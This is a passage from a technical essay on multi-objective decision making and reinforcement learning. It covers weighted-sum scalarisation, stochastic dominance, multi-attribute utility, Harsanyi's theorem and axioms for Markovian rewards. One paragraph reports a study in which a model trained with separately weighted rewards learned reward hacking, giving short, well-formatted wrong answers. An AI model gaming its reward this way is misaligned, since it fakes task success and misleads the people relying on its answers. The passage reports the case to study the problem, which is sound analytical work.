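A function with this property is affine, which means that it is a weighted sum plus a constant. To see why, let k = u(0) and f(v) = u(v) − k, so that f(0) = 0. Setting y = 0 in the equation gives f(px) = pf(x), so f grows in proportion to its input. Setting p = ½ gives f((x + y)/2) = (f(x) + f(y))/2, and doubling both sides gives f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). We can therefore split any vector into its separate objectives and add up their contributions. The weight wᵢ is the value of f for one unit of objective i and nothing else, and

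u(v) = w·v + k.

The constant k doesn't affect any comparison, so the person ranks policies by w·V, which is linear scalarisation. Conversely, every weighted sum satisfies the four axioms and depends only on V. The weights depend on the person's preferences and are positive only if the person wants more of each objective. Harsanyi's theorem also gives a weighted sum, but it starts from a separate preference relation for each objective.

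A formula under SER can be non-linear and still pass the test. For instance, ranking policies by (w·V)³ gives the same order as ranking them by w·V. The result excludes any ranking by V that no weighted sum produces.

The proof compares a lottery with a certain outcome that perhaps no policy can deliver, and the mining example shows why this matters. With only the three sites available, an alloy maker who uses ESR appears to use a weighted sum. The formula 2 − 2V₁ − 2V₂ gives 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c, and it gives the correct expected utility for every mix of them. But its weights are negative, although the alloy maker has no reason to want less of either mineral. The formula fails when we add a fourth site that yields (0.5,0.5) for certain, because it gives 0 for this site while the alloy maker's utility is 0.5.

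Someone who wants a non-linear utility function must therefore either judge policies by more than V or give up independence. Users who judge policies by V, want more of both minerals and accept the four axioms need only the convex hull, not the whole Pareto front, even if the owner rules out random choices. In that case, site c is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull, and these users would never choose it from the three sites.

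### Users who care about averages

The standard defence of SER is that some users care about averages. Rodriguez-Soto recommends SER for a navigation system that chooses a commuter's route every day, because the commuter cares more about a low average travel time over months or years than about any single trip. Rodriguez-Soto recommends ESR for a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment and so cannot average its consequences over repeated choices.

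But the commuter can keep the independence axiom. If they care about the average over a year, then that average is the outcome, and the axioms apply to lotteries over yearly averages. Suppose the policy runs n times, independently, and let Ḡ be the average of the n return vectors. The commuter's expected utility is E[u(Ḡ)], which is ESR when n = 1. As n grows, Ḡ converges to V by the law of large numbers. If u is continuous and the returns are bounded, E[u(Ḡ)] approaches u(V), so SER is a good approximation to expected utility over long-run averages.

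The number of runs can change the decision. Suppose the alloy maker stockpiles minerals and tosses a coin before each run to choose between a and b. The table shows the expected amount of alloy per run, compared with always choosing c.

| Number of runs | Coin toss each time | Always c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.402 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.460 | 0.4 |
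| Limit (SER) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The coin toss is worse than c for up to 15 runs, although SER always ranks it higher. The owner could instead alternate between a and b, which gives an average of exactly (0.5,0.5) after two runs. SER leaves out this plan because it evaluates a policy for a single run. If the outcome that matters spans many runs, the decision process should span them too, so that later choices can depend on earlier results.

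Repetition alone also doesn't justify SER. If a closed bridge slows every trip for months, the commuter's average remains uncertain however many trips they make. The approximation can also fail where u jumps. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* recommends SER for a power plant with a limit on its emissions over a whole year. If a policy's average emissions exactly equal the limit, the plant will exceed it in roughly half of all years, but SER gives the policy the same score as one that never exceeds it.

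The results of different runs must also add up to something that the user values. Treatment A is either fully effective or fully comfortable, while treatment B yields 0.45 of each. A hospital that treats a thousand patients carries out its policy a thousand times. With the product of effectiveness and comfort as the utility function, SER favours A by 0.25 to 0.2025. But one patient's comfort does nothing for another whose treatment was effective but uncomfortable, and every patient with this utility function would prefer B. SER suits the alloy maker better than the hospital because the alloy maker can combine minerals from different runs.

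### Wanting more of every objective

The four axioms do not require that more is better. If we add this condition, u must be increasing. One lottery is then at least as good as another for every user with an increasing u exactly when it first-order stochastically dominates the other, under the standard definition of dominance for several objectives.

That definition requires the dominating lottery to give every upper set at least as high a probability as the other lottery does. An upper set contains every vector that is at least as good as one of its members (Davidov and Peddada, 2013, *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions*). If the dominating lottery gave some upper set a lower probability, a person who only wanted an outcome in that set would prefer the other lottery.

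Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, uses an equivalent condition from a theorem by Strassen. One lottery dominates another if we can draw their outcomes in pairs, keeping each lottery's probabilities unchanged, so that the dominating lottery's outcome in every pair is at least as high on every objective. An increasing u is then at least as high for that outcome as for the other, so the dominating lottery's expected utility is at least as high too.

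Much of the work on ESR compares joint distribution functions. This is a weaker test because it checks only some of the upper sets. It compares the chances of exceeding given amounts on at least one objective, but not the chances of reaching given amounts on both at once, which the alloy maker cares about. In Röpke's counterexample, lottery X passes the weaker test even though Y gives at least 4 of both minerals with probability 1/3 and X never does.

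The error still appears in recent work. Rodriguez-Soto defines dominance by joint distribution functions and cites *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) as proof that every user with a strictly increasing u prefers the dominating policy. But an appendix to that paper contains a counterexample with the same X and Y. Its utility function, a smooth, strictly increasing approximation to the product of the two objectives, gives X an expected utility of about 8.55 and Y about 9.74.

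The correct test looks much harder to carry out because there can be so many upper sets. If each objective can only succeed or fail, Davidov and Peddada count 4 upper sets for two objectives, 166 for four and 7,828,352 for six. Strassen's condition avoids listing them. When both lotteries have finitely many outcomes, finding a suitable pairing is a transportation problem, a standard optimisation problem that here involves moving probability from one lottery's outcomes to the other's.

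A bigger limitation is that dominance seldom holds. Light compared two groups of online sellers, chosen so that one had a much better record of handing over orders. That group later had better averages on every measure of service, but it did not dominate the other, because it did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one transit-time measure.

Light therefore proposes a relaxed condition, which allows some losses in the pairing as long as their expected weighted total is at most a fraction γ of the expected weighted gains. With γ = 0, the condition is ordinary dominance, on which all users with increasing utility functions agree. With γ = 1, it compares only weighted sums of the averages, which amounts to linear scalarisation with those weights. Values in between cover users whose trade-offs vary within limits.

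For example, compare the coin toss between a and b with site c, giving both minerals equal weight. Whichever way the coin lands, the owner gains 0.6 of one mineral and loses 0.4 of the other, so the toss is better under this condition if γ is at least 2/3. In terms of utility, suppose an extra unit of either mineral is always worth between two-thirds of some fixed amount and the full amount. The gain of 0.6 is then worth at least 0.4 of that amount, and the loss of 0.4 is worth at most 0.4 of it, so the owner finds the toss at least as good as c. The alloy maker doesn't fit this assumption, because extra units of the more plentiful mineral are worth nothing to them.

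## When the utility function must be a weighted sum

A user who accepts the four axioms has a utility function but may not know its form. As Abbas points out in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (2010), the axioms don't restrict it in any major way. The user could answer one gamble question for each return vector, but the number of questions grows quickly. If a mine can yield ten different amounts of each of two minerals, there are 100 return vectors. After assigning a utility of 1 to the best and 0 to the worst, the user still has 98 questions to answer.

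Further conditions on preferences can narrow down the form of u. Multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts developed in the 1960s and 1970s, uses conditions on how a person's preferences about one objective depend on the levels of the others. Another approach was originally developed for societies. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) gave each person a separate preference relation and added one condition linking these to society's preferences. Both approaches can lead to a weighted sum of utilities, one for each objective, but a weighted sum of the returns themselves requires additional conditions.

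### Gambles on one objective at a time

Suppose a dam operator knows how much water the farmers will get and is comparing gambles on the amount of energy. If the operator would rank those gambles in the same order whatever that amount of water was, then energy is utility independent of water. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, worked out what follows when water is also utility independent of energy.

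Utility independence is a stronger condition than always wanting more energy. The alloy maker never wants less of either mineral, but its preferences still violate utility independence. With one unit of the second mineral in stock, it prefers one unit of the first for certain to an even chance of zero or two, because a second unit would be useless. With two units of the second mineral, it is indifferent, because both options yield one unit of alloy on average.

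Write x for energy and y for water, let x₀ and y₀ be their worst levels, and set u(x₀,y₀) = 0. The operator ranks energy gambles in the same order at every water level, and a utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. As a function of x, u(x,y) must therefore be a rescaled copy of u(x,y₀):

u(x,y) = f(y)·u(x,y₀) + u(x₀,y).

The factor f(y) is positive and may depend on the water level. Setting x = x₀ confirms the last term. If water is also utility independent of energy, the same reasoning gives

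u(x,y) = g(x)·u(x₀,y) + u(x,y₀).

Equating the two right-hand sides and collecting terms gives

(f(y) − 1) / u(x₀,y) = (g(x) − 1) / u(x,y₀).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal the same constant, c. Then g(x) = 1 + c·u(x,y₀), and

u(x,y) = u(x,y₀) + u(x₀,y) + c·u(x,y₀)·u(x₀,y).

Now let u₁ and u₂ be the operator's utility functions for energy alone and for water alone, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. If u also runs from 0 to 1, the formula becomes

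u(x,y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + k·u₁(x)u₂(y).

Panchal's lecture slides, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, based on a textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa, explain how to find the constants. The utility of the best energy level with the worst water level is k₁, the utility of the worst energy level with the best water level is k₂, and k is 1 − k₁ − k₂. With ten levels of each objective, the operator needs to answer eight questions each for u₁ and u₂ and one each for k₁ and k₂, for a total of 18 instead of 98.

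### The product term

Suppose energy and water both range from 0 to 100. Whatever the water level, the operator finds 25 units of energy as good as an even chance of 100 or 0, and further answers fit u₁(x) = √(x/100). For water, the operator finds 50 units as good as an even chance of 100 or 0, and the answers fit u₂(y) = y/100. The operator also finds (100,0) as good as a lottery with a 0.4 chance of (100,100) and a 0.6 chance of (0,0), and finds (0,100) as good as the same lottery with chances of 0.3 and 0.7. So k₁ = 0.4, k₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.3.

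Comparing two gambles shows whether k is zero. One gives (100,100) or (0,0) with equal probability, and the other gives (100,0) or (0,100) with equal probability. Energy and water are each equally likely to be 100 or 0 in both gambles, so the gambles differ only in whether the good levels occur together. This operator gives the first gamble an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.35, perhaps because the farmers need electricity to pump the water. Panchal calls objectives complements when k is positive and substitutes when it is negative. The dominance theorems for multivariate risk-averse users therefore cover people with this form of u only if k is zero or negative.

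If the operator is indifferent between the two gambles, then k = 0 and u is additive:

u(x,y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y).

A single indifference is enough here because we already know each objective is utility independent of the other. Without that knowledge, the operator must be indifferent in every such comparison, with any pair of levels (x,y) in place of (100,100). Decision analysts call this condition additive independence. It means that u(x,y) + u(x₀,y₀) = u(x,y₀) + u(x₀,y), which is the additive form.

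The product term can change the choice of policy. Suppose a steady plan always delivers (36,60), while a switching plan delivers (100,20) or (9,100) with equal probability. The table compares our operator with a second operator who has the same u₁ and u₂ but passes the test and has k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = 0.4.

| Plan | Expected utility with the product term | Expected utility without it | Value vector |
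|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.528 | 0.60 | (36, 60) |
| Switching | 0.515 | 0.63 | (54.5, 60) |

The first operator chooses the steady plan even though the switching plan Pareto-dominates it in value. The second chooses the switching plan.

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria rely on independence for their validity, often implicitly. He proposed a definition of independence based on hypothetical gambles. A designer who adds up several rewards also assumes independence, which means the utility function has no product term.

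In some cases the additive form is the only sensible one. With the product term, raising u₁ by one unit changes overall utility by k₁ + k·u₂(y). If k is positive and u₂ can fall without limit, this amount becomes negative when u₂ is low enough, and the operator would then want less energy. A negative k causes the same problem if u₂ can rise without limit. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, showed that if u has no upper limit and no lower limit, either u is additive or the person's preferences about some objective reverse. However, returns are bounded in a process with bounded rewards and γ below 1, so a product term can be harmless there.

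### From an additive function to a linear one

An additive utility function need not be a weighted sum of returns. With the amount of water fixed, the second operator prefers a certain 36 units of energy to an even chance of 100 or 0, because √0.36 = 0.6 is more than 0.5. A weighted sum would rank the gamble higher, since its average is 50 units. To get u(x,y) = w₁x + w₂y + constant, we must also assume that the operator is risk neutral about each objective, meaning that only its average amount matters when the other objective is fixed.

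Keeney describes attitudes to risk with John Pratt's measure, −u″/u′, where the derivatives are with respect to one objective. The measure is positive for the square root, which indicates risk aversion. If it is zero everywhere, u″ = 0, so u is linear in that objective.

Risk neutrality alone doesn't produce a weighted sum either. The patient whose utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort is risk neutral about each one when the other is held fixed at any level.

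These conditions also determine how much an agent needs to know about its returns. If u has a product term, a policy's expected utility depends on how often high returns on the two objectives occur together. If u is additive, its expectation is k₁E[u₁(G₁)] + k₂E[u₂(G₂)], so the agent needs only the separate distribution of each objective's return. If u is linear, the agent needs only the value vector V.

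### Harsanyi's theorem

With Harsanyi's theorem, we can derive the additive form without asking the user about pairs of objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states the theorem for an agent with several objectives. Each objective has its own preference relation over lotteries, as if held by someone who cares only about that objective, and there is also an overall preference relation. All of these relations satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so each objective has a utility function uᵢ and the overall preference has a utility function u.

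One axiom, Pareto indifference, connects them: if every objective is indifferent between two lotteries, then so is the overall preference. The theorem states that there are weights wᵢ and a constant c such that

u = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome remarked that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". With finitely many outcomes, though, the mathematics is short. Each utility function is then a list with one number per outcome. If u is not a constant plus a weighted sum of the uᵢ, linear algebra guarantees that there are changes in the outcomes' probabilities that add up to zero, leave the expected value of every uᵢ the same, and alter the expected value of u.

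Applying a small multiple of these changes to the lottery L in which all outcomes are equally likely gives another lottery M. L and M are equally preferred under every objective, but not under the overall preference. This violates Pareto indifference, so u must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The alloy maker gives an example of such a change. Suppose the outcomes are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and let each objective's utility be the amount of its mineral. The amounts of alloy are then 0, 0, 0 and 1. Moving probability in equal parts from (1,0) and (0,1) to (0,0) and (1,1) keeps the average amount of each mineral the same but raises the average amount of alloy. If we start with an even chance of (1,0) or (0,1) and move all of the probability, we get an even chance of (0,0) or (1,1). These are the two gambles in the test for the product term.

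### What Pareto indifference asks of the user

Suppose that each objective's preferences depend only on its own return. In the test for the product term, each objective then faces an even chance of its best and worst levels in both gambles, so it is indifferent. Pareto indifference requires the user to be indifferent too. It therefore rules out complements and substitutes from the start, and Harsanyi's formula becomes

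u(G) = c + w₁u₁(G₁) + … + wₙuₙ(Gₙ).

If preferences over each objective are also risk neutral, every uᵢ is linear and the utility function is a linear scalarisation. Pareto indifference then requires the user to be indifferent between any two lotteries with the same value vector. We showed earlier that this condition and the expected-utility axioms together allow only weighted sums, and that result is a special case of Harsanyi's theorem.

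Pareto indifference is more convincing for people than for objectives. If a policy change doesn't change how good anyone's prospects are, it is natural to think that it makes no difference to society. But the alloy maker has a clear reason to care about how the minerals combine, which neither objective reflects on its own. Such a user should either reject the axiom or make alloy an objective.

The axiom is disputed for people too. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject it. Such a person may prefer an even chance of (0,0) or (1,1) to an even chance of (1,0) or (0,1), because the first gamble always leaves both people equally well off, even though each person has the same prospects in both gambles. Others, following Peter Diamond, reject the independence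 axiom for the overall preference on grounds of fairness.

Pitis stresses that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are also the same in every state and for every policy. A dam operator who wants flood damage to count for more when a town downstream is full of visitors can't do this by changing the weights with the season. The flood objective has to assign a lower utility to floods at those times. Pitis notes that the theorem assumes all the preferences are based on the same probabilities, and shows that differences between the objectives' discount factors cause further problems.

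Pareto indifference does not make the weights positive. A user who always wants the opposite of what one objective favours still satisfies it. Pitis chooses the axiom partly because the overall preference may need to oppose a deviant one, such as a sociopath's. For ordinary objectives, a designer would want the stronger axiom that L is at least as good as M overall whenever it is at least as good for every objective. The weights then cannot be negative. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies versions of this result for people who cannot compare every pair of lotteries.

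Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem with a still stronger axiom, strong Pareto, which adds that L is strictly better overall if it is also strictly better for at least one objective. This rules out weights of zero. When two lotteries differ only for objective i, the overall preference must follow that objective, so wᵢ must be positive. If no such lotteries exist, because one objective's utility depends on the others', several sets of weights may fit, and we can choose one in which every weight is positive.

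### Expressing a ranking of policies with one reward

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries in general, but a reinforcement learning agent can choose only among the lotteries that its policies produce. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a version for this setting in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They ask when a designer can replace several reward functions with a single Markovian one, which depends only on the current state and action.

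They start with a rule that ranks policies by their value vectors. A single reward function R expresses the rule in a given environment if it puts all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, in the same order. Their Theorem 1 states that if any R does this, then some weighted sum

w₁R₁(s,a) + … + wₙRₙ(s,a)

does it too. If no weighted sum of the rewards gives the right order, there is no point in searching for a cleverer reward function.

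Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one, because learning algorithms for complex environments often stop at a suboptimal policy. If only the best policy mattered, the question would be trivial whenever that policy is stationary and deterministic, because the designer could reward only the action it takes in each state.

Their proof describes each policy by its visit counts, which are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's value under any reward function is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so it is linear in the counts. Starting from a policy in the interior of the set of possible visit counts, a small enough change in the counts that leaves every objective's value the same gives another possible policy. The rule ranks the two policies equally, so R must give them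 the same value. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, linear algebra then implies that the value under R is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant that doesn't affect the order.

Deterministic policies lie on the boundary of the set of visit counts, so Skalse and Abate are not quite right to describe the set as open, but the argument needs only one interior point.

The theorem doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's. Skalse and Abate explain that Harsanyi assumes a finite set of outcomes and applies Pareto indifference to every lottery over them. A process that never ends may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over those histories. Harsanyi's conclusion can fail when only some lotteries are available. For example, suppose an alloy maker can only choose between getting (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1) for certain. No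 two of these options are equal on both objectives, so Pareto indifference allows any ranking of them. But no weighted sum can rank the first three equally and the last above them. Skalse and Abate's proof avoids this problem because stochastic policies achieve values between those of the deterministic ones.

Theorem 1 applies to one environment at a time, and its weights may be negative. With the three mining sites, negative weights reproduce the ranking of an alloy maker who uses ESR. If a fourth site that yields (0.5,0.5) for certain is added, no weighted sum reproduces the ranking, but the alloy maker can still use a single reward, the amount of alloy from each site. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only rules of the SER kind, and the alloy maker's ranking now depends on more than the value vector.

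### Four rules that no single reward expresses

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules they call LexMax, MaxMin, MaxSat and ConSat. Each rule has exceptions, but in those cases the rule is no longer interesting.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first objective's value, using later objectives only to break ties | All objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
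| MaxMin | By the lowest of the objectives' values | One objective has the lowest value for every policy |
| MaxSat | By the number of objectives whose values reach a set threshold | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
| ConSat | By the second objective's value if the first reaches a threshold, and otherwise by the first | The objectives rank policies identically, or the first objective's value never exceeds the threshold, or it never falls below it |

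A single reward cannot represent MaxMin, because MaxMin ranks a coin toss between sites a and b above both sites. Under a single reward, the score of a mix in a one-step problem is the average of its members' scores, so a mix cannot score higher than all of its members.

ConSat fails in a similar way. Suppose the mine owner wants as much of the second mineral as possible but requires an average of at least 0.5 of the first. If the policy takes a with probability p and b otherwise, its value vector is (p, 1 − p). Under ConSat, the policy gets better as p rises to 0.5 and worse after that. With a single reward, the policy's score is linear in p, so it can't rise and then fall. If both minerals have the same weight, p = 0.5 is optimal, but so is every other value of p.

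MaxSat counts how many objectives meet their thresholds. Its score therefore jumps from one whole number to another, which a weighted sum of the objectives can't reproduce. LexMax ranks objectives in strict priority, which conflicts with the continuity axiom.

An agent can still learn to follow such rules by other means. Skalse and Abate mention existing algorithms for LexMax and ConSat. They also suggest a method for rules that can be written as differentiable functions of the objectives' values, such as a smoothed version of MaxMin. The agent would estimate each objective's value separately and adjust its policy in the direction that most increases the function's value.

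*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) cites earlier work by Skalse and Abate for the converse point that a weighted sum gains nothing over a single reward. This holds once the weights are fixed. If they are still uncertain, keeping the rewards separate lets the agent find a convex coverage set before the user chooses the weights.

Nonlinear additive utility functions have a related problem. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 applies when γ is at least 0.5 and covers all conceivable sequences of states and actions. If two Markovian rewards rank these sequences in the same order by their returns, then one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No Markovian reward therefore has a return equal to, say, the logarithm of the original one. Some environments are exceptions, such as one where the agent never visits a state twice before the rewards end,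 but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to use them. The dam operator whose utility is the square root of total energy therefore can't generally turn that utility into a reward for each step.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles, without showing that these utilities measure well-being.

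Suppose we could measure two people's well-being on a scale from 0 to 100, and each person's utility were the square root of their well-being. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula then gives the outcome (100, 0) a score of 10 + 0 = 10 and (36, 36) a score of 6 + 6 = 12. A utilitarian who adds up well-being instead gets 100 and 72, and so prefers (100, 0). In terms of well-being, Harsanyi's formula in this example is what philosophers call prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

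The sum is also partly a choice of notation, because multiplying e^(u₁) by e^(u₂) ranks outcomes in the same order as adding u₁ and u₂. The theorem gives a sum because it uses the utilities whose expected values represent people's preferences. The objection is that well-being may follow a different scale.

In an imaginary dialogue published in 1976, Sen explained that his own welfare numbers reflected introspection and didn't have to match anyone's observed behaviour. Harsanyi wrote a year later that refusing to call von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities welfare would be a kind of camouflage. He saw no point in avoiding the name "utilitarianism" if society should always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of these utilities.

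Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was going better than another, but their concept of well-being may have been too imprecise to determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He proposed a way to make the concept precise, then showed that utilitarianism, understood in that way, follows from his axioms.

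Broome and Mathias Risse defend Harsanyi differently, by appealing to the formal theory of measurement. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that their argument identifies a feature of expected utility theory that the objection had ignored, but finds it inadequate as a normative defence of Harsanyi.

Greaves's argument is enough for someone who only needs an agent to rank policies correctly, since the ranking is the same whatever we call the numbers. But the objection still matters because a designer could easily confuse returns with the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Returns have their own scale, such as units of energy, just as well-being does in Sen's view, while the theorem adds up utilities derived from preferences over gambles. A designer who cites it to justify a weighted sum of returns must also show that each objective is risk neutral,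 which is false for the dam operator with the square-root utility.

### Where the weights come from

A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utility it multiplies. If we measure u₁ in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger, so its weight must be divided by ten. Greaves therefore separates the question of weights from the Sen–Weymark objection. Even if each person's utility measures their well-being, the axioms don't determine how large one person's unit is compared with another's, so Harsanyi's theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

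*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allowed some people to count for more than others, and that an added assumption of equality rules this out. Even then, we need a way to compare one person's units of utility with another's. Energy and flood safety have no comparable claim to equal treatment, and the effect of weighting their returns equally would change if the designer measured energy in megawatt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours.

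Broome suggests, as the philosopher Jake Nebel explains in an online comment, that we can base comparisons of two people's well-being on our judgements about whether a benefit to one counts for more than a benefit to the other. The theorem then shows how to make these comparisons, so they don't have to be supplied in advance.

Multi-attribute utility theory already works this way for a single user. The dam operator's k₁ and k₂ came from two questions about gambles that involve both objectives, so the weights reflect the user's overall preferences. When those preferences are unknown, Harsanyi's axioms don't help in choosing the weights, because every set of weights satisfies them. Strong Pareto adds only the requirement that the weights be positive.

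The choice can greatly affect what a model learns. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematical problems with separate, equally weighted rewards for correct answers, correct format and suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

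The figures imply that the format and length rewards rose by a combined 0.696 while accuracy fell by 0.168. The total would have fallen only if accuracy had more than about 4.1 times the weight of each of the others. The paper's remedy is to adjust the weights during training, shifting weight from rewards the model has nearly maximised to those that lag behind. This may be a good way to train a model, but changing weights don't represent a fixed overall preference of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem.

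The designer may also not want a weighted sum. If good formatting is worth nothing when the answer is wrong, accuracy and format are complements. Raising the weight on accuracy would make wrong answers less attractive, but a well-formatted wrong answer would still score higher than a badly formatted one. The designer needs a product term to remove that difference.

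## Preferences over time and the form of the reward

The dam operator whose utility is the square root of total energy can assign a utility to every whole run, but generally can't convert that utility into a reward for each step. Reinforcement learning agents need rewards at each step, and most of the field assumes that users can supply them. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues set out to settle, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

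The expected-utility axioms already imply that a sum of rewards can represent preferences over runs. We can define the reward for each transition as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole run. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so the agent would need to remember all of it to compute the reward. It is harder to determine which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. These preferences must satisfy a further axiom about time.

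### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose an axiom called memorylessness. Let τ be a run that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over what happens from s onwards. Write τ·L for the lottery in which τ happens first and L follows. Memorylessness requires that

τ·L ⪰ τ·M exactly when L ⪰ M.

Under the axiom, a dam operator whose reservoir is half full in spring must rank plans for the summer in the same order whether the winter brought record profits or a flood. An operator who especially minds two dry years in a row violates the axiom, unless the state records whether last year was dry.

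Preferences satisfy memorylessness and the four expected-utility axioms exactly when each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Here t is the first transition, τ is the rest of the run, and an empty run has utility 0. For a run of three transitions, the formula gives

u = r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃).

If every multiplier equals γ, this is the usual discounted sum. In general, each transition has its own discount factor, which may be greater than 1.

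To prove the formula, we start with a transition t that leads to state s′. The function u assigns an expected utility to every lottery L that starts from s′, and we define u_t(L) = u(t·L) to score the same lotteries with t placed in front. By memorylessness, u and u_t rank these lotteries in the same order. Two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive affine map, so u_t = r(t) + m(t)·u for some number r(t) and some positive number m(t). Applying this equation to the empty run shows that r(t) is the utility of t on its own.

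The proof depends on the claim about affine maps, which is also the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose the expectations of u and v represent the same preferences. Let x* be the best outcome and x₀ the worst, and suppose the person isn't indifferent between them. By continuity, any outcome x is as good as some lottery that gives x* with probability c and x₀ otherwise. The probability c depends only on the preferences, so it is the same for both functions:

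u(x) = c·u(x*) + (1 − c)·u(x₀)

v(x) = c·v(x*) + (1 − c)·v(x₀).

Solving the second equation for c and substituting the result into the first gives u(x) = a + b·v(x), where

b = (u(x*) − u(x₀)) / (v(x*) − v(x₀)).

Both differences are positive, so b is positive too. If there is no best or worst outcome, we can use any two outcomes that the person doesn't find equally good. The middle-ranked outcome among these two and x is as good as a mix of the other two, and the same algebra applies.

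Memorylessness also means that an optimal policy, if one exists, needs to depend only on the current state. After a past run τ, the total utility is u(τ) plus a positive multiple of the utility of what comes next. The agent can no longer change u(τ), so the best continuation is the same after every past that ends in the same state.

### Additivity

Memorylessness preserves the order of two futures but not how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Suppose there is one reward and the utility of a total G is 1 − e^(−G). If the first transition earns g and the rest earns G′, then

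1 − e^(−(g + G′)) = (1 − e^(−g)) + e^(−g)(1 − e^(−G′)).

This has the form in the theorem, with a multiplier of e^(−g). After a profitable start, the person still ranks the possible futures in the same order, but the differences between them matter less.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom rules this out. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two runs that end in state s, let L and M be lotteries that start from s, and let N and K be any lotteries. For any probability p,

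p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ⪰ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

must hold exactly when

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ⪰ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

The person may prefer L to M but also K to N, so the comparison weighs one preference against the other. Additivity requires the same result whichever past comes before L and M, so the past cannot affect how strongly the person prefers L to M.

The proof that every multiplier is now 1 starts from a lottery that gives a run τ or the empty run ε with equal probability. This lottery is as good as itself:

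½τ + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½τ,

where ~ means indifference. By additivity, we can put a transition t in front of the first item on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

Taking expected utilities and doubling gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). If u(τ) is not zero, m(t) = 1. If every run that can follow t has utility zero, m(t) has no effect, so we can set it to 1. In both cases, utility is a plain sum of rewards.

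Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that additivity is hard to interpret and suggest checking one of its consequences. Additivity implies that when some parts of a run are fixed, the person can optimise each remaining part separately and ignore the fixed ones.

A plain sum has no discount factor, but we can reintroduce one by making the process stop with probability 1 − γ after each step. The expected sum then equals the discounted sum. The two can differ when utility is a non-linear function of the total. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 at each of two steps, the discounted total is 1.5, and its square root is about 1.22. With random stopping, the total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the expected square root is about 1.21.

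A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, suits goals such as winning at chess, where only the final position matters, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine. Under this axiom, each state has a potential φ, and the utility of a run is the potential of its last state minus that of its first.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues build the discount into the axiom itself. They start with a function γ(t) that assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1. For a transition t, let q be 1/(1 + γ(t)), which makes 1 − q equal to γ(t)·q. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every t and any lotteries A and B over histories,

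q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A.

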